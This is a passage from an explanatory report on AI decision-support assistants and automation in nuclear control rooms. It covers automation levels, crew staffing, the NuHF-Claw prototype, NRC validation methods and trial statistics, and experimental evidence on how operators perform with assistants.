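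*What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (2025), a review by NRC researchers, covers 123 publications from several industries. The publications overwhelmingly favour a moderate level of automation, at steps 5 and 6 of a ten-step scale that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978. At step 5, the software acts after the operator consents. At step 6, it normally acts unless the operator vetoes the action. The review describes step 6 slightly differently, as software that acts, informs the operator and allows a limited time to intervene. With the feedwater valve, the operator would then have to reverse a movement instead of preventing it.

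Nearly all the publications that discuss keeping people in the loop also recommend that people keep the authority to decide. This recommendation is hard to reconcile with step 6, where the software's decision stands unless somebody objects in time.

The agreement is also weaker evidence than the number of publications suggests. The reviewers excluded the results of any search term that returned more than 1,000 items, including broad topics such as function allocation and levels of automation. They relied on the reference lists of other publications to recover what this had missed. They report what the publications recommend but not how large the benefits were, and few of the recommendations come from tests with nuclear crews.

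The 111 publications that discuss ways to keep people in the loop recommend changing the division of tasks between the crew and the software as conditions change. During an alarm flood, the crew could hand control of the water level to the software, then take it back when the plant is quiet to stay in practice. Most of the publications recommend that the operator make the switch, because an automatic switch can surprise a person who believes they are in control. However, an overloaded operator may not have time to hand anything over.

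The reviewers apply this to a ruptured steam generator tube, where software could isolate the damaged steam generator while the operator concentrates on decisions. But the Halden crews spent most of their time noticing, checking and deciding, so automating only the actions would save little time. Software that helps the crew notice and analyse the fault could save more, and still leave the crew in control of every valve.

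### Does an assistant augment the crew or replace part of it?

Developers often present their assistants as support for the crew. In *NuHF-Claw*, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) write that their software augments human capability "rather than replacing the operator". The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) defines human oversight as requiring at least one person to monitor the system, evaluate its decisions and be able to intervene, which is a useful test of such claims.

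Designers can easily let the crew refuse advice. Idaho National Laboratory's support system, for instance, lets an operator ignore its recommendation and choose another procedure from a list. But operators might feel less free to refuse if the plant asked them to explain every refusal but never an acceptance.

Operators need time to judge the assistant's advice. In the water-level example, the crew has 12 minutes before the reactor shuts down but only 30 seconds to veto the valve movement. On the simulator that Xiao and colleagues used, one valve check took 11 consecutive screen interactions. At three seconds each, a check like that would take 33 seconds, so the valve would already be moving when the operator finished.

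The operator also needs data that the assistant hasn't used. If one faulty transmitter supplies both the assistant and the operator's display, both will show the same wrong water level. A different reading from a second transmitter would give the operator a reason to reject the assistant's advice.

An assistant could pass all these tests and still replace a crew member. If it lets four people do the work of five, each of the four has more help, but the crew has lost someone who might have noticed the assistant's mistakes. In *Automation of Nuclear Power Plants*, Husseiny, Sabri and colleagues (1990) proposed replacing the senior-operator level in a simplified plant model with a rule-based or fuzzy-logic controller, and presented this as a way to free the senior operator. The same change can be called help or replacement, depending on what the plant does with the time it saves.

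Existing American plants must by law have a minimum number of licensed operators on each shift, which limits how far they can cut crews. But the rule doesn't protect jobs above that minimum. *Demonstration and Evaluation of the Human-Technology Integration Function Allocation Methodology* (Kovesdi, Hunton and colleagues, 2022) describes an imminent need to cut operating and maintenance costs and presents automation as a significant opportunity. A plant that says its assistant only augments the crew could support the claim by publishing the number of people on each shift before and after it installs the software.

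Parasuraman and colleagues warned in 2000 that automation changes the work people do as well as replacing some of it. Even if everyone keeps their job, an operator who used to control the water level may now spend the shift checking whether the software is controlling it well.

### Smaller crews for advanced reactors

Staffing is a large part of the economic case for automating small reactors. Matching a 1,000-megawatt plant would take about 22 reactors of 45 megawatts, the size that KAERI simulates. With a conventional five-person crew for each reactor, the site would need about 110 people on every shift instead of five. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) describes plans to run many reactors across a region from one control centre.

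There is also a safety argument. Many new designs use passive safety features, such as gravity or the natural circulation of coolant, which can keep the reactor safe without quick action by the crew. Operators with fewer urgent tasks have fewer chances to make a mistake. But the NRC reviewers point out that people can still defeat a passive system during maintenance, for example by leaving a bypass valve closed.

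The evidence for smaller crews is thin. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *A human reliability analysis (HRA) taxonomy for small modular reactors (SMR)* (2026) notes that people often cite passive safety and automation as reasons for needing fewer operators, but no reliable operating experience yet supports this.

When reactors share a crew, several may also need attention at once, even if the average workload is low. Suppose one operator supervises six reactors, and each independently needs attention 5% of the time. On average, only 0.3 reactors need attention at any moment, but two or more will need it together about 3.3% of the time, or 47 minutes a day. Assuming independence is optimistic, because a storm or a grid failure could affect all six at once.

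AI controllers are not ready to fill this gap. In *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to choose control-rod movements for changes in reactor power. In simulation, the share of attempts that ended within 1% of the target rose from 6% to 92% when they increased the training examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The tests didn't cover sensor faults or abnormal operation, when a small crew would need the most help, and the researchers say the model isn't a stand-alone safety solution.

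In *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*, NRC psychologists Morrow and Hughes Green (2026) distinguish plants where operators can only shut the reactor down from plants where they may have to intervene in unexpected conditions. This distinction is more useful for thinking about crew size than the general label "autonomous". Part 53, the NRC's new licensing rule for advanced reactors, makes a related distinction between a "self-reliant-mitigation facility", which can deal with an accident without its operators, and an "interaction-dependent-mitigation facility", which needs them to act.

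A small crew is easier to justify in a self-reliant plant, if the plant really is self-reliant. In an interaction-dependent plant, the same crew might spend months with little to do and then have to diagnose a fault that the automation couldn't handle. Morrow and Hughes Green warn of this jump from low engagement to high workload, and say that lean staffing can also strain coordination and institutional knowledge. They conclude that the human role is "not disappearing", but that doesn't settle how many people will be needed to fill it.

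### NuHF-Claw

NuHF-Claw, a research prototype from Tsinghua University in Beijing, adjusts the assistant's authority based on an estimate of how well the operator is coping. A neural network identifies the event from 33 plant readings. Other software then matches each step of the written procedure to the buttons and displays the operator will need.

Next, a simulated operator works through the same steps. The simulation uses ACT-R, a long-established computer model of human thought that represents searching a screen, recalling a fact and moving a hand. A language model writes the code for each simulation. The simulation estimates how long the real operator will need, with a spread that follows NRC guidance.

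The software uses this estimate to calculate the chance that the operator will run out of time. With a fixed amount of time available, the formula is

P = 1 − Φ(ln(T/m) / 0.28)

where T is the time available, m is the median time an operator needs, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If the median is 10 minutes and the operator has 15, the chance of running out of time is about 7%. If the simulation has underestimated and the true median is 12 minutes, the chance is about 21%. A modest error about one operator's speed can therefore triple the risk.

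A second language-model program estimates the chance of a mental error from conditions such as task complexity. Xiao and colleagues say this takes less than 150 seconds, but the plant could change a lot in that time. A statistical model called a Bayesian network then combines the two estimates with the simulated operator's workload and signs of confusion.

If the combined risk is low, the assistant may help with minor navigation between screens. If the risk is high, it may only suggest actions and must explain the risk. The operator must then approve each action before the software carries it out. Xiao and colleagues don't give the thresholds.

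This rule preserves the operator's formal authority, but it requires the most approvals when the operator is least able to consider them. Many of the publications in the NRC review instead propose giving the machine more routine work when the operator is overloaded. The gate also responds mainly to the risk of operator error, so a calm operator with plenty of time would score as low risk even if the assistant had misdiagnosed the plant.

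### How Xiao and colleagues tested it

Xiao and colleagues recruited three graduate students in nuclear science, none of them licensed operators, who shut down a reactor on a full-scope simulator and had an incentive to work fast. Later in the paper they refer to six participants. Sessions lasted 20 to 40 minutes each and about three hours in total, which fits six people better than three.

Xiao and colleagues report that the simulated times closely matched the students' cursor movements, but they don't publish the comparison. They also report that workload questionnaires confirmed the model's estimates. The model's published ratings for separate aspects of workload, such as effort and time pressure, are all multiples of five, so they look more like questionnaire answers than the output of a continuous model. The questionnaire scores aren't published separately, so readers can't check them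 against the model's estimates.

The experiment might support using the simulated operator as a rough guide to how long a task takes. It doesn't show that the gate makes anyone safer, because the paper reports no comparison of people working with and without the gate, and no count of unsafe recommendations it stopped. Xiao and colleagues plan longer tests with working control-room crews.

### The objection to monitoring operators

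The researchers recorded the students' screens, cursor movements and behaviour on video. They want later versions to measure eye movements, pupil size and electrical activity in the brain. They don't discuss who would see this data or whether operators would accept the monitoring.

An operator might reasonably worry that a manager could use the recordings to judge their fitness for the job. The software may also classify rereading a step or pausing to check a second instrument as confusion, although this is often what a careful operator should do. If operators learned that pauses raised their risk score, they might check less.

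Crews already accept some observation, since supervisors watch them and examiners test them every year. But if an operator stops, a supervisor can ask why, and the operator can explain. Operators would need an equally simple way to correct software that infers confusion from their pupils or cursor movements.

Designers could avoid much of this by measuring the work instead of the person. Some of the publications in the NRC review suggest changing the allocation when the number of tasks rises or new ones arrive faster. A count of active alarms and unfinished procedure steps would show that a crew was busy, with no need to record anyone's eye movements or brain activity. The count would not detect an operator who was tired or confused during a quiet shift, but a supervisor in the same room would have a fair chance of noticing.

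## How are crews tested with an assistant?

The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (2012), usually called NUREG-0711, describes a much more demanding test than the NuHF-Claw experiment. NRC staff use it to review an applicant's design for a new control room or a change to an existing one. It is older than today's language models, but it calls for trials with crews whenever a change may alter operators' tasks or make them more demanding, as an assistant that diagnoses faults almost certainly would.

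### From operating experience to validation

The guide divides the work into 12 elements, and the final test with crews is part of the tenth. Most of the earlier elements determine what the crews will be tested on. Suppose a company is developing an assistant to help operators respond to a ruptured steam generator tube.

The designers first review problems with earlier systems, probably including the misleading valve light at Three Mile Island. They then work out which functions keep the plant safe and divide these between people and software. At this step they would choose between consent and veto. Next, they do a task analysis, listing the alarms, readings and controls the crew needs for each task. To isolate the damaged steam generator, for example, the crew needs each steam generator's radiation reading, water level and valve positions.

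The company also has to justify the number of operators and use risk analysis to find the human actions that matter most for safety. It uses all of this to design the displays, procedures and training. The guide recommends small tests during the design work, so operators should see the assistant before the final trial.

The company makes two checks before that trial. It first compares the displays with the task analysis. A missing reading counts as a discrepancy, and so does a display that no task needs, because it adds clutter. A chat window added in case it was useful could fail this check. The company then compares the displays with design guidelines, and even a partial departure counts as a discrepancy.

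The next step, integrated system validation, is the final test of whether crews can run the plant safely with the complete control-room design. Afterwards, the company confirms that the installed version matches the one it tested, and monitors operators' performance to check that the conclusions still hold. Monitoring would be especially important for a machine-learning assistant, since a model update could change its advice after the test.

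### A validation trial

The people who run the trial must never have worked on the design, although they may work for the same company. They recruit licensed operators with a realistic range of ages and experience, rather than trainers or engineers. The NRC guide excludes participants who belong to the design organisation or took part in earlier evaluations, as well as crews chosen because they perform well. The trial should include both the smallest crew the plant allows and a crew of normal size.

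The scenarios must cover ordinary operation, accidents, and failures of the instruments and displays. They should also include a sudden change from a quiet shift to many signals at once. The guide warns against choosing mostly familiar accidents that fit the procedures well. Its example of a hard diagnosis is a tube rupture with failed radiation monitors, similar to the one that delayed the Halden crews.

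For each scenario, the company states before testing which measures decide whether the design passes and which only help to explain the result. A pass limit can come from an engineering calculation, performance with an existing system, or expert judgement. Setting it in advance prevents the company from choosing a limit to fit the results. For example, if the limit for isolating a steam generator is 20 minutes and the slowest crew takes 24, someone might otherwise argue for raising the limit to 25.

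Operators train with the new system until their performance stops improving, but they don't practise the test scenarios. This makes the comparison fair to the assistant, because operators are no longer learning how to use it. The training doesn't reproduce months of daily use, though, during which operators might gradually check the assistant's advice less. A pilot trial with different operators then reveals problems with the test.

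At the start of a run, the test staff brief the crew from a standard script and describe the plant's condition, as at a shift change. The simulator introduces the fault at a set time or when a reading reaches a set value. Test staff play the field operators on the telephone and give scripted answers to likely questions. The simulator records the plant's behaviour and the crew's actions, while cameras record the room. After the run, the operators fill in questionnaires. They should do this before the debrief, since discussion could change their answers. The debrief is the best chance to ask why the crew accepted or rejected a piece of advice, although people who now know what was wrong may remember being more suspicious than they were.

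If a crew misses a limit, the company records a discrepancy and works out its cause and its effect on safety. It must resolve any failure on a pass/fail measure before it can accept the design, normally by testing the fix in the same way that revealed the problem. Retraining and retesting the same crew would be weak evidence, because that crew now knows the scenario. The guide also calls for a margin of error, since real performance may vary more than performance in a trial, and for a statement of the trial's limitations. One limitation is that a simulated plant loses no money when a cautious crew shuts it down.

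### What to measure

The most direct measure is whether the crew completes the critical tasks, such as closing the steam outlets of the damaged steam generator. But trained crews usually complete them with or without help, so the measure may not reveal a difference between two designs. A list of required actions also misses harmful actions that nobody expected, so the guide calls for recording those separately.

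Response times are more sensitive, but a faster response isn't always better. A crew that accepts every recommendation without checking will do very well on this measure when the assistant is right, but will make the wrong move just as quickly when the assistant is wrong. Plant parameters, such as the lowest water level during a run, come from the simulator's log rather than anyone's opinion, but they are affected by the scenario. That is why a broken steam pipe could make the Halden crews look faster at cooling the reactor.

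Researchers usually measure workload with questionnaires. The most common is the NASA Task Load Index, which operators use to rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. They fill it in after the scenario, when they may have forgotten how a particular step felt. For the Instantaneous Self-Assessment, operators give a single rating from 1 to 5 during the scenario, which relies less on memory but interrupts the work. The two measures can disagree. Hughes, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 2*, found that operators at analog panels gave higher ratings during the scenario than operators at touchscreens, but reported only about half as much frustration.

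Sensors avoid the interruption, but their signals are hard to interpret. One brain rhythm, theta, tends to increase with workload. In the same experiment, theta rose 61% above its resting level when operators monitored an instrument and 89% when they made a single check, although they rated monitoring harder. Hughes and colleagues suggest that a similar pattern in a faster rhythm reflected fading attention. If a small increase can mean either an easy task or an inattentive operator, it is little help in choosing between two displays.

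Researchers can measure situation awareness by stopping the simulator, hiding the displays and asking operators a question, such as whether the level in steam generator B is rising. The pause breaks the crew's concentration, and the question may hint that something is wrong with B. An operator with an assistant can also answer correctly by repeating its message without understanding it. The method reveals more when the message is wrong, because the answer then shows whether the operator believed it.

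Eye trackers could be particularly useful for studying over-reliance because they can show whether an operator looked at the radiation reading before accepting the assistant's diagnosis of a tube rupture. But people can look at a number without taking it in, and an operator who never looked may have heard a colleague read it aloud.

Measures of communication are also easy to misread. In the experiment by Hughes and colleagues, operators completed only 57% of exchanges correctly for simple checks and 67% for control actions. They still made relatively few errors in the tasks, because most of the missing parts were acknowledgements and confirmations. If a crew talks half as much with an assistant, the assistant may have saved them unnecessary questions or stopped them from checking each other.

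An experienced observer can often tell which of these has happened. But observers can usually see whether the assistant is on, and those who expect it to help may rate the crew more generously when it is. Comparing separate ratings of the recordings by two observers will expose careless ratings, but not an expectation that both observers share. The guide's general remedy is to compare related measures and investigate when they disagree.

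### Where to run the trial

| Setting | What the crew works with | Best use | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Desktop microworld, such as Rancor | A simplified plant on a computer | Comparing early designs with many participants | Leaves out most of a real plant's complexity |
| Part-task simulator | Some of the plant's systems or tasks | Testing one display or procedure | The crew can't follow a fault into systems that are missing |
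| Idaho's Human Systems Simulation Laboratory | Touchscreen bays that imitate a plant's panels | Trying an assistant in different control-room layouts | Glass replaces the real switches |
| Halden's laboratory | Digital control rooms with full plant models | Controlled experiments with licensed crews | The screens may be unfamiliar to crews from older plants |
| A plant's own full-scope simulator | A copy of that plant's control room | Final validation | Hard to modify and heavily booked |

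*The evolution of the Human Systems and Simulation Laboratory* (Hall, Joe and colleagues, 2022) explains why researchers don't just use the simulators that plants already own. A training simulator has to match its plant exactly, so researchers can't easily rearrange it to try a new display. Plants also need their simulators for training, and in a 1992 survey these ran for an average of 2,000 hours a year, or about 38 hours a week.

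Halden built its research simulator in 1983, and Idaho National Laboratory began its own in 2010, mainly to help older American plants replace analog equipment. The Idaho laboratory acquired 15 touchscreen bays that can display the panels of different plants, and its researchers can change the layout of the room. It also works with power companies that supply qualified operators. Researchers also study how well touchscreens imitate real switches. The NRC's *Research Information Letters* include a February 2026 comparison of physical and touchscreen panels.

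*Evaluation of a Basic Principle SMR Simulator* describes a multi-reactor simulator that the International Atomic Energy Agency gave to Halden. The agency had designed it for teaching, so in late 2019 the researchers ran a small study to find out whether it was suitable for experiments.

Simple simulators make large samples affordable. Yang, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Human Performance Analysis Depending on Operator Expertise*, note that most recent data on human error come from licensed operators in full-scope simulators, whereas Idaho's researchers have tried to collect such data on simplified ones. Their study compared students with operators, and Rancor with a more complex simulator. Park, Boring and colleagues (2022), in *Human Unimodel for Nuclear Technology to Enhance Reliability (HUNTER) Demonstration*, also compared students with professionals on Rancor. Researchers testing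 an assistant could use Rancor to learn which of two warnings people notice sooner. It may be less suitable for testing how a crew responds to a wrong diagnosis, because the conflicting evidence may lie in a system that the simplified plant doesn't have.

### Can students stand in for operators?

Researchers at the NRC's Human Performance Test Facility have studied this question for more than a decade. They simplify the simulator and the procedure for students, aiming to give them the same kind and amount of mental work an operator would have. They call this approach "equal but different".

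*Novices as Models of Expert Operators* (Lin, Matthews and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 students with two groups of experienced operators. The students and 18 of the operators used a touchscreen simulator, and the other 30 operators used a full-scope analog one. On the touchscreens, students and operators did not differ significantly on any scale of the NASA questionnaire, or in heart-rate variability, brain activity or blood oxygen in the brain. On another questionnaire, the operators reported less demand from three kinds of spatial and visual processing.

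Workload seems to have depended more on the simulator than on the operators' experience. Only one of the 18 operators using touchscreens had a high overall workload, compared with 12 of the 30 using analog panels. But the analog group also followed a longer procedure, so the panels may not be the cause.

Lin and colleagues conclude that trained novices can stand in for expert operators in research that looks for human factors problems. Their evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that two groups are equal. If individual workload ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, a comparison of 18 people with 71 would miss a true difference of 10 points about half the time. The published counts also contain errors. For example, the workload table lists 60 ratings of time pressure from the 30 operators at the analog panels.

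Hughes and colleagues appear to describe the same two operator groups in more detail. They recruited 48 former operators, some from the nuclear navy, and paired them into 24 crews. Nine crews used the touchscreens at the NRC's headquarters, and 15 used the analog simulator at its training centre in Tennessee. Each crew dealt with a loss of all alternating-current power. The operators had to check an instrument once, monitor one for a change, or operate a control.

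Overall, the operators rated monitoring as the most demanding task, which matches the facility's earlier experiments. An exception was the balance-of-plant operators at the analog panels, who had only one monitoring step each. Hughes and colleagues conclude that findings from digital simulators can be "conditionally generalized" to analog ones. The condition is important because the procedure had 69 steps on the analog simulator and 48 on the touchscreens. Performance was also hard to measure on the analog simulator, so the researchers compared the operators' communication instead.

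A researcher played the supervisor in every crew and told the operators what to do at each step. This made the runs comparable but left the operators little to diagnose. The results therefore give some support for using students to find out whether a display is tiring or confusing, but almost none for using them to test whether a crew would catch an assistant's mistake. Operators reject a false diagnosis because they know how the plant should behave, and the facility simplified the tasks so that students wouldn't need this knowledge.

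*Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6* (Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing an assistant than the earlier comparisons of simulators. It compared automation by consent with automation by veto and found mixed effects on workload and speed. The second of its two experiments also measured how much participants depended on the automation, which was not relevant to the earlier comparisons.

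### An example trial

Suppose a plant wants to test an assistant that diagnoses faults and recommends procedures. It recruits 16 licensed crews, and each crew completes eight runs on a full-scope simulator, four with the assistant and four without. The four events below are invented but partly based on Halden and the Idaho prototype.

| Assistant | Event | What the assistant does | What the trial compares |
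| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | A tube breaks in one steam generator | Names the correct steam generator and recommends E-3 | Time to isolate it, with and without the assistant |
| Wrong | A relief valve sticks open, but its signal reads closed | Diagnoses a leaking pipe elsewhere | Whether and when the crew shuts the backup valve |
| Silent | A tube breaks and the radiation monitors fail | Shows no warning | Time until the crew notices the rising water level |
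| Unavailable | A charging pump stops | Goes blank halfway through the procedure | Steps that the crew misses or repeats on paper |

A crew would recognise an event it had just dealt with, so each event needs two versions of similar difficulty. A tube might break in steam generator B in one version and in C in the other. Half the crews get the first version with the assistant and the second without it, and the other half get the reverse. Half the crews in each group do their assisted runs first, which makes four arrangements. Within each arrangement, the four crews meet the events in four different orders, so that every event comes first for one crew, second for another, and so on. Practice, fatigue and an accidentally harder version should then affect both conditions about equally. The NRC guide recommends this kind of balancing because random assignment only works well with a large number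 of crews.

Balancing can't remove every effect of order. A crew that starts with the assistant may learn from it which readings to check, and then do better in its unassisted runs. Comparing just each crew's first four runs avoids this, but leaves only eight crews in each condition.

This trial would probably underestimate how often crews follow bad advice, because the assistant gives correct advice in only one of its four runs and a crew might soon stop trusting it. A real assistant might be right 99 times out of 100, and crews might trust it much more. The plant could reduce the problem by letting crews use the assistant in ordinary training for several weeks beforehand, so that they had mostly seen it work.

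The plant also has to set the pass limits before the first run. A limit on the time to shut the backup valve would be sensible, but it can't on its own show the assistant's effect, because the Halden crews with the false valve signal missed such a limit without an assistant. The plant needs a second criterion, such as that crews given the wrong advice take on average no more than two minutes longer than crews without it.

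At 45 minutes each, the 128 runs would take 96 hours, or about two and a half weeks of a training simulator's normal use. Training, briefings and debriefs would take more time. Few plants could provide 16 crews.

### How many runs are enough?

Suppose that all 16 crews shut the backup valve in time despite the wrong advice. The true failure rate could still be well above zero. If crews fail with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

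p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a crew succeeds in every run of an eight-run test, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 31%. A crew that failed 31% of the time would still succeed in all eight runs in about one of every 20 such tests.

| Independent runs | 95% upper bound with no failures | 95% upper bound with one failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 31% | 47% |
| 16 | 17% | 26% |
| 30 | 10% | 15% |
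| 59 | 5% | 8% |
| 299 | 1% | 1.6% |

Demonstrating a failure rate of around one in a million, Bye's figure for nuclear process control, would take about three million runs without a failure. Crew trials cannot come close to that number, so a plant needs other evidence for very low failure rates. The validation chapter of the NRC guide sets no minimum number of crews, but it requires applicants to document the statistical and logical basis for their conclusions.

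Repeat runs with the same crews add less information than independent runs. If eight crews do four runs each, the formula gives a bound of about 9% for 32 runs without a failure. But the runs aren't independent, because a careful crew is likely to be careful every time. If a crew's results have a correlation of 0.3, the 32 runs contain about as much information as 17 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 16%. Even this higher bound applies only to faults and crews similar to those in the trial.

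Small trials can detect large effects. At Halden, all seven crews given a false valve signal failed, and the other seven succeeded. If the signal had made no difference, all seven failures would fall in that group by chance only once in 3,432 times. Moderate effects are much harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 20% to 10%, the plant would need about 200 independent runs in each condition.

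Measuring times takes fewer runs than measuring failure rates, because every run provides a time even if nobody fails. Suppose the time each crew saves with the assistant has a standard deviation of four minutes. A trial with 16 crews could then estimate the average saving to within about two minutes either way, which is enough to detect a three-minute saving from correct advice. But if no crew followed wrong advice in 16 runs, the true rate could still be one in ten.

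## Do crews perform better with an assistant?

In experiments, people usually work faster with an assistant when its advice is right. It is much less clear whether a licensed crew also runs the plant more safely. Many of the participants were students, and very few experiments tested what people do when the assistant is wrong.

### Students choosing an abnormal procedure

The most favourable nuclear result comes from an experiment on choosing abnormal procedures. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) summarise it alongside their own work in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*. The participants were 32 graduate students with backgrounds similar to those of new operators, who first completed training and qualification tests. With the support system, they made 25% fewer errors and took 25% less time to decide, and their decisions were 18% more accurate.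 They also had a lower mental workload and preferred working with the system.

These percentages don't show how well the students did without help. If the errors and the accuracy describe the same decisions, and both changes are relative, then accuracy must have risen from about 58% to about 69%, so the students still got about three in ten decisions wrong with the system's help. Licensed operators who already know the procedures would make fewer errors without help, so they might benefit less.

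Abbas and colleagues also mention a rule-based design for the first response to a nuclear emergency, which reduced the number of tasks by 95% in scenario tests. This figure measures how much work the software takes over, but not whether a crew would notice if the software did one of those tasks wrongly.

More software doesn't always produce a clear benefit, even when it works. Hall and colleagues compared the three types of computer-based procedure in Rancor with 27 participants, about nine for each type. They expected people to find the most basic type the least usable, but the results only partly supported this.

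### A simulated chemical plant

Abbas and colleagues ran their own experiment on a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. Like nuclear operators, the participants had to watch readings, respond to alarms and follow procedures on a screen. Each worked through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes. One group had only the on-screen procedures, while the other also had a panel with AI advice. The paper reports 47 participants in total, but its group sizes of 23 and 25 add up to 48.

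The panel named the cause of a predicted failure before the alarm sounded, showed a shortened procedure, and gave an exact setting for the controller. It chose the procedure with an influence diagram, a probability model that engineers build from expert knowledge. The model gives each possible action an expected value:

EU(a) = Σ U(a, h) × P(h | e)

Here a is the action, h is a possible fault, e is the evidence from the plant, and U is how good the result would be if h were the true fault. The model recommends the action with the highest total.

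Suppose the pressure in the methanol tank is falling because either the automatic controller or the main nitrogen supply has failed. Adjusting the nitrogen by hand is worth 10 points if the controller has failed and nothing if the main supply has. Switching to the backup supply is worth 4 points if the controller has failed and 10 if the main supply has. If the model estimates a 20% chance that the main supply has failed, adjusting by hand has an expected score of 8 and switching has an expected score of 5.2. Once that chance rises above 37.5%, the recommendation changes to switching. These numbers are invented, but they show how advice can reverse as new readings arrive. The panel's acknowledgement button blinked whenever the suggestion changed, which would be useful on a quiet shift but could be another distraction during an alarm flood.

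The group with the AI reacted sooner, recovered the plant faster, had fewer alarms and followed the prescribed settings more accurately. But the two groups were about equally successful at recovering the plant and had about equally serious consequences, such as shutdowns and overheating. Abbas and colleagues observed that when alarms came in quick succession, participants with the AI found it difficult to recover the plant and to follow the recommended settings precisely.

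The AI group also reported a lower workload but scored lower on situation awareness. This contradicts the paper's abstract, which lists increased situation awareness among the benefits. The abstract may be referring to the finding that, within the AI group, people who acknowledged suggestions more often scored higher on one awareness measure. That correlation doesn't show that the assistant raised awareness, because more attentive people may have acknowledged more suggestions.

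The overall performance score is also confusing. The group without AI did better on it. Yet the paper defines the score in one place by recovery time, on which the AI group did better, and in another by how correctly the participant stabilised the plant. Abbas and colleagues report group averages on a common scale from 0 to 1, without effect sizes or tests of whether chance could explain the differences.

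Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's recommended setting as optimal and measured participants' deviation from it as error, so the experiment didn't test bad advice. Eye tracking showed that people with the AI panel looked more at its suggestions than at the procedure. This probably saved time because the suggestions were good, but if a suggestion had been wrong, the same habit could have made participants slower to notice the mistake.

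### The lumberjack effect

Researchers have studied automation for much longer in aviation and other fields, and many expect a trade-off in which more automation improves routine performance but people do worse when it fails. This is called the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the idea using their 2014 meta-analysis, a combined analysis of earlier experiments.

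The meta-analysis covers 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. A system has a higher degree of automation if it does more within one of the four stages of a task or also takes on a later stage. The researchers ranked the versions in each experiment by degree of automation and by results, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of +1 means the result always rose with more automation, and −1 means it always fell.

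| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit in routine work is the best supported of these results. The evidence for a drop in performance after a breakdown comes from nine experiments. The loss of situation awareness was barely significant in a test that looked for an effect in only one direction. In a test for an effect in either direction, the probability of such a result by chance would have been about 10%, above the usual 5% limit.

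Performance after a breakdown seemed to suffer most when automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. In six experiments that included this move, its correlation with such performance was −0.90. However, the published results show that only two of the six measured it, and both came from the same group in Berlin. The finding is plausible, but there is much less evidence for it than the size of the correlation suggests.

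If this finding is right, the software in the earlier water-level example passes the point where the meta-analysis found the greatest harm as soon as it suggests a valve position, even if the operator has to approve it. The two levels of automation that most publications in the NRC review favoured are therefore past that point too. The researchers also doubted that a medium degree of automation is best, because each increase seemed to bring both benefits and drawbacks. They recommended keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a breakdown would be serious.

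None of the 18 experiments used licensed nuclear operators. Fourteen used students, and only three used experts (drone operators, air traffic controllers and pilots).

In the meta-analysis, "performance after it broke down" covers cases where the automation stopped and people had to do the task themselves. The researchers counted following wrong advice separately, as a sign of poor situation awareness. The breakdown figure is therefore relevant to a control-room screen that goes blank, but it can't be used to predict how many crews would follow a false diagnosis.

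### Tests with nuclear operators

*Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning's reply to Kaber, had already questioned why design guidance relied on such models. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they then tested the lumberjack effect on data from a Halden experiment with licensed crews.

The experiment dates from 2002, and its original purpose was not to test the lumberjack effect. Eight crews in a full-scope simulator used a computer-based procedure for testing the plant's pressure relief valves. They used a manual version and three increasingly automated ones, each in a different scenario.

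Each scenario began with a routine test of about 30 minutes, in which the crew or the software opened and closed 16 small valves that control the relief valves. During the test, one relief valve stuck open. The software couldn't continue because the plant no longer met the conditions for the next step, and the crew was supposed to shut a backup valve. Another fault followed, such as a leak or a failed cooling pump, and then the reactor shut down automatically. Each event used the relief system again, so the crew had to deal with the stuck valve while handling other problems.

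More automation had no detectable effect on response time, task performance or workload. Situation awareness increased with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. But operators also reported poorer cooperation with the software and more difficulty staying involved in the procedure as automation increased.

*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a set of slides from a talk by Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), gives the size of these effects. After differences between individuals were set aside, the degree of automation explained 41% of the variation in ratings of cooperation and 20% in ratings of involvement. The slides give 30% for situation awareness, but the formula that reproduces the other two percentages gives 11%. The larger figure may come from a separate test for a steady rise across the four versions, for which the researchers later also reported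 30%.

In an experiment at the French utility EDF, also from 2002, participants did routine work more efficiently with automated procedures. The experiment found no effect on their performance when something failed, or on their situation awareness or workload. Judging by the statistics, only about six people took part, so it could easily have missed an effect on performance during failures. One slide describes the participants as mostly engineers who worked alone and didn't have to use the procedure software, while a later slide lists them as licensed operators.

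In a third experiment, at Halden in 2009, automation took the simulated plant from a cold start to 50% power, and operators supported it when systems failed. The researchers expected the operators to lose track of the plant. They looked for signs of this in situation awareness scores, task performance, video and interviews, and an expert observer pressed a button whenever a crew seemed to have lost track. They identified 17 probable cases and 127 in which the operators had kept track, but after a closer review they concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent. This is surprising because the automation controlled the whole plant and was unfamiliar to the operators. However, the experiment didn't include a less automated version for comparison, so it can't show whether the operators would have done better with less automation.

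### The objections and replies

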